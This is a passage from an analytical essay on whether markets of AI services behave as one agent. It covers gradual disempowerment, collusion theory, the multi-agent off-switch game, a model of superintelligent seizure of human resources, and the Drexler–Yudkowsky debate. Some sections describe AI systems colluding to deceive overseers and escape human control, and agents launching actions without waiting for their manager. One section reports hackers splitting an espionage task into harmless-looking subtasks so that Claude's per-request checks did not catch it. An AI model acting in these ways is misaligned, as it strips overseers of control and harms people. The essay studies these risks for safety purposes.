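As long as such gaps remain in the group's preferences, its members can gain by closing them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group free to sign any contract will end up behaving like a single utility maximiser. They present this as an informal argument and list its weak points, which are that members need similar beliefs about which offers will come, that they must look further ahead when signing contracts than the simple model has them do when trading, and that bargaining must not break down.

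Whether a market of AI services acts as one agent therefore depends largely on who can make binding promises. The company that sells a parsing service can sign a contract about next year, as can a long-lived agent with a bank account, but the service itself cannot if it owns nothing and forgets everything after each job. If AI also makes contracts much cheaper to negotiate and enforce, a market could come closer to acting as one agent even while its components stay narrow.

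### Wealth as voting power

Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that a competitive equilibrium, in which supply meets demand and no trader can move prices alone, maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. Each trader's weight is the inverse of what one more unit of income is worth to that trader. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* note on the paper points out that those who need goods least therefore get the greatest weight.

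DeLong's *The Market's Social Welfare Function* derives the weights by comparing two conditions. If the weighted sum of traders' utilities is at its maximum, a little more of any good must add the same amount to the sum whoever receives it. In a market, each trader buys until the last unit of money brings the same utility whatever it is spent on. Both conditions can hold only if a trader's weight, multiplied by the utility that trader gets from an extra unit of money, is the same for everyone.

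Suppose the two traders are people, taken together, and a group of automated firms. They divide 100 units of energy and 100 units of land, and each has the same logarithmic utility:

utility = ln(energy) + ln(land)

With this formula, doubling a small holding adds as much utility as doubling a large one. An extra unit of money is worth half as much to a trader who is twice as rich, so the weights are proportional to wealth. If people hold 0.9 of the wealth, they get 90 units of energy and 90 of land. Moving one more unit of energy from the firms to people would add about 0.9/90 = 0.01 to the weighted sum and subtract about 0.1/10 = 0.01, so the move would gain nothing. If people hold only 0.1 of the wealth, they get 10 units of each. Both divisions are Pareto optimal, so both would pass a test of efficiency alone.

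The link between wealth and weight holds well beyond this formula. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) describe a broad class of preferences for which a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted geometric mean of utilities. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* calls the principle behind market weights "one dollar one vote".

Negishi's theorem implies that, under standard assumptions, any efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so the existence of such a sum is no evidence that a single agent planned the outcome. The weights also shift whenever wealth changes hands, and nothing in the market works to preserve them, whereas an agent with lasting goals would try to stop others from altering those goals. The theorem also assumes that nobody can move prices and that trades do not harm outsiders, so a market with colluding sellers or heavy pollution need not maximise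 any such sum.

### Losing influence without a plotter

The fall from 0.9 to 0.1 can happen without theft. It takes about 46 years if the wealth of the automated firms grows by 10% a year relative to people's. People could still end up with more of some resources. If the supply of energy grows from 100 units to 2,000 over the same period, people's tenth is 200 units, up from 90. The supply of land does not grow, so their holding falls from 90 units to 10.

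The example treats the firms as if they had purposes of their own. Shareholders legally own the firms, and if they actually decide how the firms spend their money, people's share stays close to 1 however automated production becomes. The main dispute is therefore whether legal ownership would continue to give people control.

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how a market of automated companies could harm people without acting as one agent. In his "production web" scenario, companies first buy software that assists managers, then software that replaces them. The companies closest to full automation grow fastest and increasingly trade with one another. Boards and regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing, though profits look excellent. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and breathable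 air. No company plans this, and replacing any one of them would change little, because another would take over its role.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that these AI systems are failing their own owners, since an AI manager that served its shareholders well would tell them that the business was on course to kill them. This is a good answer to the part of the story in which people don't understand what is happening, but it is less convincing where they do. A shareholder who knows that the industry is draining the water supply still loses money by being the only one to stop. Shareholders would therefore need an agreement or a law, which capable AI advisers might help them reach.

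Kulveit and colleagues begin their account of gradual disempowerment with the same competitive pressure and extend the argument to governments. States now depend on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. A state that drew its revenue from automated firms and its security from machines would need its citizens much less, as some oil-rich states already do. It would also be less likely to pass laws that might protect people's economic share. In the two-trader example, this would remove the obvious remedy of taxing the firms and returning the money to people.

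Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, answered on LessWrong that he doubted such a failure would happen if developers could cheaply align each AI system with its designers' intentions. People would then still own the capital and have very capable help defending their interests. The outcome may then depend on who has the aligned systems. If they serve companies and ministries, each may do exactly what its client asks while ordinary people lose influence, and the wealth-weighted sum would show no loss of efficiency. People who own shares, vote and have good advisers are in a much stronger position than people who live on wages that automation has pushed down.

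### General ability spread across a network

A market with no common purpose could still acquire very broad abilities. Tomašev and colleagues think general capability may first arrive in this form, as patchwork AGI. They compare a network of agents to a company, which can do things none of its employees could do alone, and to a financial market, which combines scattered information through prices. Unlike the market, the company has management and a strategy. A patchwork could take either form, and they leave open which will arise in which circumstances.

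AI systems have some advantages over people in forming such groups. They can exchange information very quickly, they may be copies of one model, and a coordinating agent can deal with every member directly instead of going through layers of managers. The network stays sparse if every new link between two agents takes weeks of engineering. Tomašev and colleagues think that common communication standards could eliminate almost all of this work, and that the network might then grow more complex faster than people can build safeguards for it. A patchwork could also hire people for narrow jobs that it could not do itself, while the agents alone set the objectives.

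Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for the emergence of such a system by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how often new combinations produce new abilities. They also suggest looking for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. Such a cluster would be a better candidate for a unified agent than the market around it, since its members could build up shared plans and records.

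A patchwork of systems can also be dangerous without any goal of its own. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a hacking group that used Anthropic's model Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out. The hackers supplied the goal, and splitting up the work got the campaign past safeguards that examined one request at a time.

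### Agents that accept correction only when alone

Making each service in a market safe might make the whole market safe. The relevant property is corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) showed that a system can have a selfish reason to be corrigible if it is unsure what people want. Suppose an agent thinks an advertising campaign is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 8. Launching it at once is worth 1 on average. First asking a manager who knows which it will be is worth 5 on average, because the manager will approve the campaign only if it would bring a gain.

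Real managers make mistakes, which lowers the value of asking. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out the limit when the agent's uncertainty follows a bell curve. The agent waits for the manager as long as

|expected value of acting| ≤ variance / (2 × the manager's error parameter)

With a variance of 1 and an error parameter of 1, the agent waits if the expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5. A more confident agent either acts or gives up without asking.

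They then add a second agent with its own campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to bring 0.48 and the other's to bring −0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them and gets 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent can launch its campaign without asking the manager, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. Each cell of the table gives agent 1's expected value, then agent 2's.

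| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers waiting to launching (0.49 against 0.48). Agent 2 is also willing to wait if agent 1 scraps its campaign. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better by launching (0.41 against 0.39), and if agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03). The only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch, overriding the manager. Each launches because, if it waits and asks the manager, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

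The problem disappears if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values. What the other agent does then adds the same amount to all three of an agent's options, so it cannot change which one is best. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case any number of agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together. But small departures from this case are enough to break the result. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign expects to contribute 0.55 when it thinks the other will act. That is over the limit, so it stops waiting. Agrawal and colleagues found the same kind of failure for several other ways of combining the two values.

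Services in a market usually have different clients, which the advertising example leaves out. An earlier version of the paper has a simpler game in which two countries' AI systems respond to a threat to undersea cables by either acting at once or waiting for human approval. Agrawal and colleagues give each country a payoff of 6 if both systems wait and 3 if both act. If only one system acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by matching the other, so both could wait or both could act, depending on what each expects of the other.

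These models have only two agents, which choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, and the margins in the advertising example are tiny. They prove that the failure is possible, but not that it is common among real services. The failure also requires that the agents have the power to override the manager. If the advertising account accepts payments only with the manager's signature, an agent that would rather not wait has to wait anyway. Access limits like those Miller and Drexler proposed in 1988 therefore protect against this failure in a way that testing each agent's willingness to wait does not.

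### Whether trade makes seizure unprofitable

Some economists think that even a hostile AI system might prefer trading with people to robbing them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc that people own. He starts with a case in which people can still punish the system, then removes their advantages one at a time.

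When people can punish theft, the system trades instead of stealing as long as the threat of punishment is credible. The threat is credible only if punishing a theft costs people less than tolerating it, which may not hold for small thefts. If a service overcharges 1,000 clients by 1 each, and taking action costs a client 5, no client will act. A regulator that could act for all of them at a cost of 200 would do so, because their combined loss is 1,000.

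In the next case the system is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals and people can move their production to a rival's territory. It can steal everything now and earn little later, or take a smaller amount in every period, which Thompson calls skimming. It skims if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Here δ is the system's discount factor, S is what it gets from stealing everything, T is what it gets in each period from skimming, and s is what it gets in each later period after a theft. Suppose S, T and s are 100, 30 and 10. The threshold is then 70/90, or about 0.78. With a discount factor of 0.9, skimming forever is worth 300 and stealing is worth 190. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values are 60 and 110, so the system steals.

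The same condition applies to a monopolist that people cannot escape. Taking everything today would leave people little reason to produce tomorrow, so a patient monopolist taxes them instead. In the last case, the system has only one chance to take anything, so people produce just enough to live on. Since the system cannot take zinc that nobody has produced yet, it has to pay in advance if it wants more.

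Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor leave, and the system is impatient. He thinks a digital system would probably be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. But the model gives less reason to expect protection against takeover than this conclusion suggests. In the monopoly case, the takeover has already happened, and the model only determines how much the ruler takes. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. In both the rival and the monopoly cases, the system never trades, because it always gains more by skimming or taxing.

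The argument also depends on the system having a use for what people produce. Thompson argues that it would, because of comparative advantage: even if the system could make zinc more efficiently than people, its computing power might be worth more elsewhere, so it would leave the zinc to them. But suppose that after a theft the system can build machines that bring in 40 per period, more than the 30 it could skim from people. The threshold becomes 70/60, which is greater than 1, so the system would steal however patient it is. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee people a living. If a person produces 10 using land and energy from which a machine could produce 12, the system gains by taking them.

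Thompson considers a system that needs nothing from people. He argues that it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them by accident, for example through pollution, and that they could pay it to stop. If it had no use for their goods, though, it is unclear what they would pay with. The argument about advance payment has a similar gap, because advance payment protects only future output. A system could still take a mine even though it cannot steal the zinc that is still in the ground.

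The other protections can also fail together. Rival systems may agree not to compete for people, and some researchers expect superintelligences to do this. Punishment fits a market of narrow services best, since a client can stop paying a service or cut off its computing power. But the threat weakens as clients grow dependent on the service. If a theft costs a firm 10 and switching to another supplier costs 5, the firm will switch. If it has dismissed everyone who could do the work and has no other supplier, shutting the service off might cost 50, and by Thompson's condition the firm would put up with the theft.

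## Theory of when separate sellers can sustain collusion

In Thompson's model, a superintelligence refrains from stealing only if it cares enough about later income. Sellers face a similar choice whenever they could undercut a rival, and economists have worked out how patient sellers must be for high prices to last.

### Repeated play

In the two-seller game with 100 customers, each seller earns 500 per round if both charge 20, but a seller that charges slightly less while the other stays at 20 earns almost 1,000. Suppose the game repeats with no fixed end, and both sellers follow the rule of charging 20 until either one charges less, then charging the competitive price of 10 forever.

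With a discount factor of δ, keeping to the rule is worth

500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500 / (1 − δ)

Undercutting earns a seller 1,000 once and nothing afterwards, so keeping to the rule is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. With δ = 0.6, for example, keeping to the rule is worth 1,250. The threat is believable because, once one seller charges 10, the other cannot gain by charging a different price.

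Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a study for the European Commission, extend the calculation to n equal sellers. If the market as a whole yields a profit of Π per period, each seller's share is Π/n, and the condition becomes

Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

An extra seller makes collusion harder because each seller then has a smaller share to lose and more customers to win by undercutting. Π cancels out, so market size makes no difference, and sellers patient enough to hold a price of 12 can also hold a price of 20.

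Retaliation may come late. If rivals notice a cut only after k periods, the undercutter earns Π in each of them, which is worth Π(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) in total. Comparing this with the value of keeping to the rule gives

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n

Ivaldi and colleagues derive the two-seller version of this condition for firms that set their prices for several periods at a time. The table gives the lowest discount factor that sustains collusion. Its last column uses the same condition to give the longest time a price cut could stay hidden without making undercutting worthwhile, at an interest rate of 5% a year.

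| Number of sellers | Minimum δ if rivals notice after 1 period | Minimum δ if rivals notice after 5 periods | Longest a cut could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.871 | 14 years |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.979 | 2.2 years |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 75 days |

The need for patience therefore hardly limits collusion among software sellers. A program can change its prices every hour, and at a discount rate of 5% a year the hourly discount factor is about 0.9999944. If rivals noticed every price cut within the hour, about 180,000 equal sellers could meet the condition for collusion.

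A buyer can make collusion harder to sustain by holding larger, less frequent auctions. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government bought vaccines in bulk, which made each auction more valuable to win and the next one more distant. Suppose the investment firm that buys parsing services awards a whole year's work in one auction. At 5% interest, up to 21 equal bidders could still sustain collusion. If the firm awarded five years' work at a time, at most four could, but it would be stuck with its supplier while better services came on the market.

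Sellers also discount the future if they might never meet again. If the game has a one-in-five chance of ending each period, δ can be at most 0.8, and no more than five sellers can collude. A service that competes for a single job against strangers has no future profits to protect. However, the company that runs the service and collects the money may bid against the same few companies thousands of times a day.

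### Agreeing on a price and noticing a cut

The condition shows that collusion could last once sellers had settled into it, but not that they would reach it. Patient sellers could also settle on 12 or 17, take turns winning, or compete at 10. This is an example of what game theorists call the folk theorem, that almost any outcome that gives each player more than competing would can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economists cannot predict from theory which equilibrium an industry will reach. Two identical sellers might both think of 20 because it is the most that customers will pay. If their costs or products differ, no price stands out as clearly.

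*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that laboratory experiments support the prediction that collusion is harder with more firms. If patience were the only requirement, thousands of sellers could collude, so the difficulty may come more from finding a shared strategy. Experiments in which learning programs and language models set prices test whether software can find such a strategy on its own.

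Sellers must also be able to tell when somebody has broken the rule. Ivaldi and colleagues present a simple model of this problem, in which each of two sellers observes only its own price and sales. In some periods, with probability µ, no customers turn up at all. A seller that makes no sales can't tell whether it has had a bad hour or a rival has undercut it. If sellers ignored bad hours, each could cut its price and let the others blame their luck, so they have to start a price war after every bad hour, even when nobody has cheated. The two sellers can sustain collusion this way if δ(1 − µ) is at least 1/2, and the same calculation for n sellers gives

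δ(1 − µ) ≥ 1 − 1/n

When δ is close to 1, this means µ can be at most about 1/n. However patient the sellers are, ten of them cannot sustain a high price this way if customers fail to appear more than 10% of the time, and a hundred cannot if customers fail to appear more than 1% of the time. If customers fail to appear 5% of the time, ten sellers can still collude, but each hour without customers has to set off a price war of about 18 hours, so price wars take up nearly half of all hours. The number of sellers therefore matters much more when prices are secret than when everyone can see them.

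A client that runs its own auctions can use this. In the four-agent example, Agent A could tell each parsing service only whether it had won, and vary how much work it offered from day to day. Public price lists have the opposite effect, since any seller's program can check its rivals' prices every few minutes. But hiding prices makes it harder for customers to compare offers.

New sellers can also disrupt collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two sellers who know that in each period a newcomer will appear with probability e and charge the competitive price. The threshold rises to 1/(2 − e). Even if newcomers appeared in 99 hours out of 100, the threshold would be only 0.990, which patient software sellers easily meet. But they would get the high price in only one hour out of 100. Easy entry can therefore leave sellers little to gain from collusion even when collusion remains stable.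 A new company can enter quickly by renting a general model and writing instructions for it, if the model's owner offers the company the same terms as everyone else.

### Drexler's conditions

In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, Drexler asks whether superintelligent systems that only answer questions would conspire to deceive the people asking. He lists five conditions that help collusion and five that disrupt it. The table lists them alongside the results for sellers.

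| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Support from the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Yes, but only weakly when sellers are patient and prices are public |
| The scheme survives some defectors | One defector ruins it | Not tested: the model assumes that one undercutter takes every customer |
| Similar actors | Diverse actors | Partly: unequal market shares raise the threshold |
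| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved | Yes, strongly |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | Little common knowledge | Not tested: the model assumes that each seller expects retaliation |

On similarity, Ivaldi and colleagues show that if the smaller of two sellers has a market share of s, the threshold is 1 − s, so a seller with 1% of the market has as much reason to undercut as one of a hundred equal sellers. They add that unequal shares usually reflect differences in costs or products, which also hinder collusion. Drexler is more concerned with shared histories and goals, which these formulas leave out.

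His 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, includes a sixth pair, in which free communication helps collusion and restricted communication disrupts it. The sellers in the formulas coordinate without messages. Communication would help them most in settling on a shared strategy, a stage the formulas skip.

Drexler argues that designers would choose most of the conditions that disrupt collusion anyway, because those conditions produce better answers. Several different systems propose solutions and others look for faults, so any one critic could expose a deception. Each system is a fixed version that keeps no memory between problems and receives only the information it needs. Suppose each critic would go along with a deception 90% of the time, independently of the others. Ten critics would all go along 35% of the time, and fifty critics 0.5% of the time. If the critics were copies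 of one model and always made the same choice, the chance that all of them go along would stay at 90% no matter how many the client hired. Even when the critics are independent, the client still has to check whether an objection is right.

A market makes some of Drexler's conditions harder to meet. In 1988, Miller and Drexler relied on reputations to keep sellers honest, and reputations require a record of what each seller has done. That record turns single, unobserved decisions into repeated decisions that rivals can see. Wiping a service's memory after each job doesn't erase the record, since the company selling the service can keep every price it has seen. The conditions are much easier to meet when one client assembles the systems and decides what each may know than in an open market, where nobody has that authority.

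### Cooperation without repeated play

Many AI safety researchers had assumed that several superintelligent systems would act together against people no matter how their designers arranged them. When Drexler posted his argument on an online forum in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, defended that assumption.

Yudkowsky argued that if twenty systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it would be arrogant to expect people to be able to stop them. He suggested that each system could simulate a range of others it might be dealing with, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. People could not join the bargain, in his account, because they could not model the systems well enough to know which ones would keep it. If this worked, the systems could cooperate without meeting repeatedly or observing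 one another, so the formulas for sellers would not apply, and restricting memory and observation would give little protection.

The systems would not need to share a goal to collude. Suppose two of them can escape human control only if both keep quiet, after which a coin toss decides which one controls the future. If winning is worth 1 to each system, and losing the toss is worth 0, the same as being shut down, then keeping quiet is worth 0.5 on average. A system would be indifferent between keeping quiet and being shut down only if it valued the other's victory at −1. Yudkowsky concluded that designers could rely on rivalry to prevent collusion only if they gave the systems exactly opposite goals, and he thought current training methods were far too imprecise for this.

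Another participant questioned whether the systems would side with one another. If they had different goals, each might as well ally with people, especially if training had given some of them goals that partly matched human ones. The coin-toss example excludes this option by assuming that people would shut both systems down.

Drexler replied that Yudkowsky's argument did not address his proposal. He claimed that some arrangements of systems would prevent collusion, and an example of one that failed could not refute that. In 2015, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had complained that nobody had stated the case for inevitable collusion explicitly enough for him to check its assumptions. Drexler said that seven years later he still had not seen such a case, and he thought dismissing the whole approach would require something close to a theorem.

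Yudkowsky accepted that some possible sets of twenty superintelligences must include one that betrays the rest, but he wanted to know which systems people could build with current training methods. He also accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but he doubted that they could do anything powerful enough to protect the world from the stronger systems that would soon follow. Drexler thought they could, by designing defences and testing them against simulated attacks before dangerous systems arrived.

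Copies of one model are a harder case for Drexler, because they have little reason to betray one another. He recommended that clients treat answers from several copies as a single source. Designers could also deny the copies a shared clock, so that they could not coordinate the timing of their actions. They could also rerun each copy from a saved state with different inputs to see whether its account changed.

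Another safety researcher found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups, but agreed with Yudkowsky that two superintelligent systems in an unrestricted game would probably collude. His example was debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

A small calculation shows why the number of systems might matter. Suppose a successful deception is worth 100, shared equally, and any system can instead expose it for a guaranteed reward of 1. With two systems, each stands to gain 50, so it keeps quiet if it thinks the other is at least 2% likely to do the same. With twenty, each stands to gain 5 and needs nineteen others to keep quiet. If their choices are independent, it must think each of them is at least 92% likely to do so. Collusion is much more fragile in larger groups under this assumption, but Yudkowsky denies that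 the choices would be independent. If each system can predict the others accurately, they may all reach the same decision, and adding more of them changes little.

Neither side has shown how well real AI systems could predict one another. Drexler's claim is easier to defend because he needs only one arrangement that works, and his design also gives people more ways to detect a failure. But his argument isn't enough to show that a market would prevent collusion, because somebody has to choose diverse systems and control what they learn about one another.

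### High prices without threats

In the cases discussed so far, sellers keep prices high by threatening to retaliate, as Calvano and colleagues' definition of collusion requires. The usual alternative explanation for high prices is that sellers have failed to optimise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can be high even when sellers make no threats and do optimise.

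Their result depends on regret, which compares what a seller earned with what it could have earned by charging one fixed price throughout:

regret = profit from the best single price in hindsight − profit actually earned

Suppose that in the two-seller game a program charges 16 in all twenty rounds, while its rival charges 20 in ten of them and 14 in the other ten. The program wins the ten rounds in which the rival charges 20 and earns 6,000. If it had always charged 19, it would have won the same rounds and earned 9,000, so its regret is 3,000, or 150 per round.

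A no-regret program is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever its rival does. Such programs seem harmless because they are designed only to increase their own earnings. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if both sellers use a common type of no-regret program, prices eventually reach the competitive level. The proof guarantees this only after an enormous number of rounds. With twenty price levels, the bound on that number contains a factor of about 10^78. Real programs may reach competitive prices much sooner.

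The outcome changes if only one seller learns. Suppose the other picks a random price between 10 and 20 every round. The learner finds that its best price is 15, which wins half the rounds and earns it an average of 250 per round. The random seller wins the other half, at an average price of 12.50, and earns an average of 125 per round. Customers pay 13.75 on average, well above the competitive price of 10, even though the random seller never reacts and so cannot be threatening anyone.

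The random seller can do much better by mixing prices between about 13.70 and 20, with odds chosen so that the learner earns the same whatever it charges in that range. At 14 the learner would win 92% of the rounds with a margin of 4, and at 18 it would win 46% with a margin of 8, so both prices earn about 3.68 per customer. A tiny adjustment to the odds then makes a price just below 20 the most profitable price for the learner. The random seller undercuts that price about 63% of the time, and each seller earns about 368 per round. The profit gain is 368/500, or 0.74. This matches the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who find an average price of about 74% of the monopoly price in a market where production costs nothing.

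The learner also profits from this arrangement. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the other seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a substantial share of the monopoly profit. They also consider learners that meet a stricter standard called no swap regret, which means the learner could not have earned much more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, for example by charging 15 every time it had charged 18. Against this kind of learner, the best random strategy forms an equilibrium in which neither seller could earn appreciably more by switching to any other pricing program. Neither seller in this equilibrium has a rule for punishing the other.

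The random seller could earn 900 in a round by charging 19 while the learner charges almost 20. But if it kept undercutting, the learner would lower its price too. From outside, this looks much like retaliation, although the learner is only adjusting to what has been profitable, and a regulator who searched its code for a punishment rule would not find one. The example also complicates Drexler's advice to use fixed systems with no memory. Such a system cannot retaliate, but its fixed behavior can keep prices high when it faces a learner.

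Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts the mathematics but objects to the word "collusion". He argues that collusion depends on the choices of two or more parties, while here only one seller behaves uncompetitively. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) acknowledges the distinction but uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level, because the price itself harms customers. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) focuses on the programs' designers, and finds that Q-learning programs produce roughly competitive prices when each designer chooses settings in its own interest, and high prices when the designers coordinate their choices.

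### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Prices can also rise because sellers misread their own data. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales and leave their rivals' prices out. In one of their examples, production costs nothing and each seller's average demand is

demand = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

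The competitive price is about 1.56, and a single owner of both businesses would charge about 2.08. Suppose the two sellers' prices happen to rise and fall together. When a seller raises its price by 1, it loses 1 unit of demand but gains 0.4 because its rival has raised its price too. It sees a net loss of only 0.6, concludes that customers care little about price, and charges more. This mistake leads both sellers to the monopoly price of 2.08 if their prices always move together exactly, while sellers whose prices move independently end up at the competitive price of 1.56.

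Wu and Zeevi find that this kind of accidental monopoly is fragile. Sellers learn about demand by varying their prices a little at random. When both gradually stop experimenting at the same rate, prices settle at different levels in different runs, mostly above the competitive price. When one seller experiments much more than the other, prices gather around the competitive level. The seller that experiments more gets a better estimate of demand, which gives its rival a reason to experiment more too. If both keep experimenting, prices converge to the competitive level, although each seller keeps losing a little money by charging prices it knows are slightly wrong.

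A seller that includes its rival's prices in its model avoids that cost, so Wu and Zeevi expect such sellers to prevail. They describe the high prices as "failures to learn" rather than collusion. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that prices can remain high when sellers experiment for an initial period and then stop. So whether sellers correct the mistake depends on how long they keep testing. A company that sets its prices once from a month of trial data might never discover the error.

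These results weaken a definition of collusion based on punishment because customers can pay nearly the monopoly price even when nobody is punishing anyone. Looking for secret agreements would not help either, because none of these sellers has made one. US law has focused on such agreements for more than a century, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains.

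Regret is a better warning sign. Two sellers that hold their price at 20 by threatening each other earn 500 each per round, but in hindsight either could have earned 900 by charging 19, so each has a regret of 400. The random seller earns 368 while the learner charges almost 20, so the random seller's regret is more than 500. The sellers that misjudge demand also have regret, because each could have earned more by charging less. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a way to regulate pricing programs based on regret, and researchers have designed audits that estimate regret from a seller's records. High regret doesn't distinguish between threatening rivals, exploiting a learner and making an honest mistake, so a regulator that wanted to punish only deliberate conduct would need other evidence.

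## Software economies that were built and tested

Four years after Miller and Drexler published their design, *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992), from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described a working market for computer time and presented it as the first distributed computational economy to be implemented. Later researchers used markets to set prices, train learning programs and divide work among language models. Most wanted efficiency rather than safety, but several also recorded how their markets became unstable or how programs exploited them.

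### Renting idle computers

Spawn let programs rent other people's office workstations, which sat unused for much of the day. Each idle machine auctioned its next slice of time, typically a minute. Programs sent sealed bids, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, or nothing if it was the only bidder. Administrators gave each program a steady income, which it could divide among subtasks on other machines. A program could not create more money.

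Money worked well for setting priorities. In a simulated network of 64 machines, three programs with incomes in the ratio 3:2:1 received machine time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. On six real machines, money entered the market at 6 cents per second, so the price should have settled at 1 cent per second for each machine. The price averaged 0.98 cents and fluctuated by about 13%.

Prices in a single auction were much less steady. Waldspurger and colleagues simulated three bidders with incomes of $1, $2 and $3 per auction, whose bids rose as their money accumulated. The price averaged $6, equal to the bidders' combined income per auction, but swung between $3 and $8. A winner spent much of its savings and could not bid strongly again for several rounds. Waldspurger and colleagues suggested replacing the auction with a rule that divides machine time in proportion to income.

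Spawn also had a feature that would be risky in an open market. Subtasks of one program could declare one another "friendly", so that their bids would not drive up each other's prices. If two friendly subtasks bid 9 and 8 and an outsider bids 3, the winner pays 3 instead of 8. This is sensible when one user is paying for both subtasks, but independent bidders who used the feature would form a bidding ring. Waldspurger and colleagues said they had not tried to protect the system against users who cheated or forged currency.

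### Late information and price wars

Huberman, Hogg and Kephart, who all worked on Spawn, had already studied simpler models of what they called computational ecosystems. They found that programs acting on old information could make a system oscillate or even behave chaotically, never settling into a pattern.

Suppose 100 programs share two identical machines, and each moves to whichever machine was less busy in the last report. If the report shows 60 programs on one machine and 40 on the other, all 60 move, and the second machine has all 100. After the next report, all 100 move back. The programs cause these large swings by reacting in the same way at the same time. If only a tenth of the programs on the busier machine moved each time, the numbers would settle into a mild swing between about 53 and 47.

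Waldspurger and colleagues thought computer markets might be less stable than human ones because people differ more in their opinions and decide more slowly. A market in which many services run on one general model would have the same weakness. As a remedy, Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005) proposed giving out misinformation selectively in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*. That could stop everyone from moving at once, but participants would have to accept a market operator that sometimes misled them.

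Prices can oscillate even when information is current. In the late 1990s, IBM researchers studied "pricebots", programs that set prices for sellers, and "shopbots", which compare prices for buyers. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, expected billions of trading programs to join the economy and wanted to know how they would affect it. Greenwald and Kephart (1999), in *Shopbots and Pricebots*, analysed and simulated such a market. The pricebots that caused the most trouble were short-sighted ones, which chose the price that would earn them the most against their rivals' current prices. Kephart and Greenwald (1999), in *Shopbot Economics*, found that short-sighted pricebots fall into cyclical price wars when some buyers, but not all, look at only one seller.

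The two-seller game from the first section shows why. Each unit costs 10, and each of the 100 customers will pay up to 20. Suppose 40 customers now pick a seller at random without comparing prices, so each seller gets 20 of them whatever it charges. The other 60 buy from the cheaper seller. If one seller charges 20, the other does best by charging 19, which brings it 80 customers and a profit of 720. They take turns undercutting each other until one charges 13. The other would then earn only 160 by cutting to 12, but 200 by charging 20 and selling only to the 20 customers who don't compare prices, so it goes back to 20. Its rival then moves to 19, and the cycle starts again.

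Customers pay about 16 on average over the cycle, although neither seller looks beyond its next move. The sellers have no agreement, though an observer who saw one jump from 14 to 20 and the other follow from 13 to 19 might suspect one. The undercutting would continue almost to cost if every customer compared prices, and both sellers would stay at 20 if none did.

More sophisticated pricing did not reliably prevent these wars. Kephart and Brooks, in *Pricing information bundles in a dynamic environment*, compared five strategies, ranging from one that required perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power to one that required very little of either. Every strategy led to stable prices when buyers cared mainly about quality, but most led to large price wars when buyers cared mainly about price. Later experiments found that programs that learn from many rounds can escape the cycle by learning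 to collude.

### The Hayek machine

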